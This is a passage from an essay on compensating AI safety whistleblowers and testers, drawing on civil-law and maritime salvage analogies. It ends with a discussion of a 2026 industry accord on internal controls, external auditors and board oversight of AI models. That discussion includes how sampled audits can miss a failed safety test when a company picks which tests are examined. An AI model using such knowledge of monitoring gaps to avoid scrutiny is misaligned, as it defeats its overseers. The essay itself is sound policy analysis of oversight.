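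Germany's Civil Code lets you recover your expenses for helping a neighbour if your help suited the neighbour's interests and their actual or likely wishes. You can recover what you could reasonably consider necessary, even if the plumber you hired failed to stop the leak. You normally get nothing for your own time, but German courts allow the usual fee if the work belongs to your profession, so a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can charge for it. France's Civil Code also requires compensation for losses the helper suffered as a result.

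These rules resemble make-whole compensation because they repay reasonable costs without offering a profit. The helper doesn't need a contract, or even a conversation, with the person who benefits. The professional's fee suggests that outside testers should be paid for their work too, since a security specialist who finds a flaw has done work that companies normally pay for.

The comparison fails because a whistleblower usually acts against the company's wishes and for the benefit of the public, and can't bill the several million people who might have suffered a cyberattack. German law does disregard the wishes of the person being helped if the helper performed that person's duty and the public interest required it. By analogy, an employee who reported a critical safety incident after the developer illegally hid it would have performed the developer's duty, and the developer should cover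 the cost. That would stretch the doctrine a long way, and it would not help an employee who reported a danger that broke no law.

English law mostly rejects claims for payment for unrequested help. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance* (1886), Lord Justice Bowen reasoned that people shouldn't have to pay for benefits they never agreed to, but he recognised an exception for help given at sea.

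### Maritime salvage

When volunteers save a ship in danger, its owners have to reward them. The International Convention on Salvage of 1989 bases the reward on factors such as the value saved, the danger, and the volunteers' skill, expenses and speed. The reward can't exceed the value of the ship and cargo they save. Under the rule of "no cure, no pay", volunteers who save nothing usually get nothing.

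Maritime salvage is the best legal precedent for paying disclosers more than they lost. The reward compensates salvors for the risk of failed attempts and encourages people to keep tugs ready. Few people think worse of salvors for accepting it, although seafarers have a separate duty to save lives.

But a court can value a saved ship, while nobody can know what a dangerous AI test would have done if the company hadn't cancelled it. The salvage convention requires no payment from the people a salvor saves, and someone who rescues only people may go unpaid unless others save property at the same time. This matters for AI because its worst risks threaten lives. An owner can also defeat a claim by reasonably forbidding the rescue, and an AI company would forbid most disclosures if that were enough to avoid paying.

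An exception for pollution fits AI better. Under "no cure, no pay", salvors had little reason to help a nearly worthless tanker, even if it was about to pollute a coast. The convention therefore makes the shipowner pay salvors' expenses when a ship threatens the environment, even if they fail to save the ship. If they prevent or limit the damage, they can get up to 30 percent more, or in special cases up to double their expenses. Under a similar rule, a tester who spent $2,000 investigating a dangerous flaw would get $2,000 back. If the work prevented or limited harm, the tester could get up to $2,600, or up to $4,000 in special cases. Those sums would tempt few people to invent flaws, but they wouldn't repay a dismissed employee unless lost pay counted as an expense.

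### Comparing the payers

Both legal models make the person who benefits pay. In AI safety the beneficiaries are scattered, so someone has to choose a payer.

| Payer | Is it fair? | Is it independent? | What incentive does it create? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company at fault | Yes, it caused the loss | No, it is the discloser's opponent | Discourages retaliation if the sums are large |
| All large developers, through a levy | Mostly, though careful firms subsidise careless ones | Yes, if outsiders run the fund | Little at a flat rate |
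| Taxpayers | Yes, they share the benefit | Usually, unless the disclosure embarrasses the government | None for the company |
| Philanthropy | Donors volunteer but caused none of the harm | Depends on the donors' own interests | None for the company |

A company that retaliates against a discloser should pay for the harm, because it chose to retaliate and because retaliating again would cost it less if someone else paid. But the company can delay payment by fighting the claim for years, or it can offer a settlement on condition that the employee stops talking, which compensates the discloser but keeps the public from learning more.

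A levy could solve the problem of timing by letting the fund pay the employee within weeks, take over the claim, and pursue the company itself. If the fund eventually recovered half of what it paid, $10 million would support $20 million in payments. The levy could also rise for companies that retaliate, much as an insurer charges more after an accident. If a company with $5 billion in revenue pays $1 million a year and its retaliation costs the fund $2 million that it can't recover, doubling the company's levy for two years would cover the loss. Developers should have no say over individual claims, because they would be judging their own critics.

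Taxpayers have a good reason to pay when there is no wrongdoer, and a fund of $10 million a year would cost each American household only about eight cents annually. But the government both regulates AI companies and buys their systems, so it might be slow to pay someone who exposed a failure in a military contract or at the regulator itself. An independent board with a fixed budget would reduce that risk.

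Charities can act fastest because they don't have to wait for Congress, and they already provide most of the legal help for AI insiders. But donors can lose interest and stop giving, and they may own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, led an early investment round in Anthropic. There is no evidence that this has influenced any payment to a discloser. Still, an employee who planned to report Anthropic or one of its rivals would want to know about his investment before accepting help.

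### Four groups with different claims

An employee who suffers retaliation has the strongest claim to full repayment, because the employer deliberately caused the loss. This includes safety staff whose job is to raise concerns, since their salary doesn't compensate them for losing that job. Someone who resigns in protest, as Coxon did, has a weaker claim against the company if it did nothing to push them out. A public fund might still help if the warning was valuable, but it would be paying for a public benefit rather than correcting a wrong. Employees who lose little could reasonably be repaid only their costs, unless the regulator decides it needs rewards to attract information it can't get otherwise.

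Outside testers have no duty to look for flaws in their own time, so the objection that money taints a duty hardly applies to them. A company that uses a report to improve its product should pay close to the normal price for it. Since a company can't owe a fee to everyone who emails it, a fair arrangement would pay the testers whose reports the company acts on and give all good-faith testers a safe harbour.

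A tester who finds a serious flaw has a duty to tell the developer, because doing so usually takes little effort and silence could hurt people. The tester shouldn't make the report conditional on a fee. An offer to stay quiet in exchange for money looks like extortion even if the flaw is real, and a developer that pays may be buying silence about something its customers need to know.

A funder doesn't owe extra money to grantees who accepted publication as a condition of their grants just because their names appear in a database. But their consent means less if every funder in the field insists on publication, and agreeing to have their names and grant amounts published does not mean agreeing to public criticism of their productivity or to a subpoena from a company they had criticised. Funders can foresee those risks better than first-time applicants can, so they should explain them before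 applicants accept a grant and help with legal demands that arise from the funded work.

What researchers are owed depends on what their job already pays for. A salaried scientist whose contract includes publishing has no more claim to a bonus for a negative result than for a positive one. Salvage law similarly rewards people already under contract to help a ship only for going beyond that contract. The employer still owes the scientist working time to write and permission to publish, and if it refuses permission, it is mainly responsible for the failure to publish. A student whose fellowship ends before the write-up has no salary to cover the extra month, so the funder should pay for it.

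Consent matters for whistleblowers too. A journalist, campaign group or lawyer who encourages an insider to speak should explain how often whistleblowers suffer retaliation and how rarely they win compensation. Many will still choose to speak, but an organisation that gains a story or a political victory from an insider's sacrifice bears some responsibility for what happens to that person afterwards.

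### Honest mistakes and conflicts of interest

Suppose the engineer reports the weak test environment, and investigators then find a second barrier that the company had kept secret from most staff. The report was wrong, but it was reasonable given the evidence the engineer had. If the company has fired the engineer by then, should anyone pay compensation?

Salvage law would offer little to an engineer whose report proved mistaken, because the report saved nothing. The German rule on unrequested help is a better model, since it judges expenses by what seemed necessary at the time. Refusing to repay people who turn out to be wrong would discourage the most useful warnings, which often come before anyone can be sure. An engineer who sees a 30 percent chance of being mistaken would expect 30 percent less repayment. The refusal would also give the company a reason to hide reassuring information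 until after the engineer has spoken.

Davis's account is stricter because it requires the employee's beliefs to be true as well as reasonable, so a mistaken report would be excusable at most. That may be the right judgement of the act, but it doesn't mean the employee should bear the loss. Compensation for the loss should depend on good faith and reasonable evidence, while a reward for valuable information can depend on the information being correct.

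People who are accused by mistake are owed something too. A manager may lose a promotion over a danger that never existed, or a small company may lose a customer. Reporting confidentially to a regulator first limits this damage, which is another reason to prefer it when there is time. A discloser who learns of a mistake should correct it as prominently as they made the original accusation. Someone who keeps repeating an accusation after seeing the evidence against it is no longer acting in good faith and loses the claim to compensation.

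Disclosers may also have something to gain. They may own shares in a competitor, hope for an award, or dislike the manager they accuse. None of this makes a test result false, and a rule that protected only people with pure motives would invite companies to attack every whistleblower's character. It is better to ask disclosers to declare their interests and then check the evidence. The people who decide on payments should have to declare their interests too.

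### The audits that six companies agreed to

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. It has four layers, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
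2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the response.

*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force told companies in October to report incidents. The accord got its first deadlines on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the six companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

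The accord is the most concrete step so far towards moving the burden from individuals to institutions, but it is voluntary. It sets no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight. Desai (2026) says in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs an audit firm that would benefit from stricter standards, but the point is a good one, because the same firm could help design a company's controls and then approve them.

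Auditors can face a version of the whistleblower's problem. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also written by someone in the industry, argues that careful auditors need protection from cheaper, careless competitors. If, hypothetically, a thorough audit costs $2 million and a superficial one $200,000, and both satisfy the accord, the thorough firm is asking its client to pay ten times as much for a greater chance of bad news. Even a good auditor may struggle because, as Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

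More than 100 researchers and organisation leaders, including Kokotajlo, had proposed stricter terms eleven days before the accord. Their open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would bar evaluators who work inside AI companies from accepting payment that depends on their findings or doing other significant business with the companies they examine. The signatories also asked for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A levy could provide that funding, since the company under review couldn't cut it off.

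None of the accord's four layers protects an employee who reports a problem, even though audits will still depend on such employees. Suppose a company has run 1,000 safety tests, one of which revealed a serious failure, and the auditor examines 50 chosen at random. The chance of finding the failure is 5 percent. If the company chooses the 50, the chance may be zero. An employee who tells the auditor which test to examine can raise the chance to nearly 100 percent.

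Answering an auditor's questions should be safer than going to a newspaper, because the company invited the auditor. But the dispute over Korbak's dismissal from OpenAI concerned this kind of contact, and employees might not assume that an invitation protects them. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to allow candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. Auditors could make these conversations safer by routinely interviewing everyone on a team, so that the company can't easily tell who mentioned the failed test.

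The accord does little for the other groups. It gives outside testers no safe harbour, and it doesn't help a grantee who receives a subpoena or a student with a failed experiment. Employees of companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, get nothing from it. Even at the six signatories, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. In its letter, the Forum asks for the findings to be published as well, with only temporary and limited redactions. Without publication, an employee who sees the board ignore a serious finding has to decide whether to disclose it, and the accord would not cover the cost of doing so.
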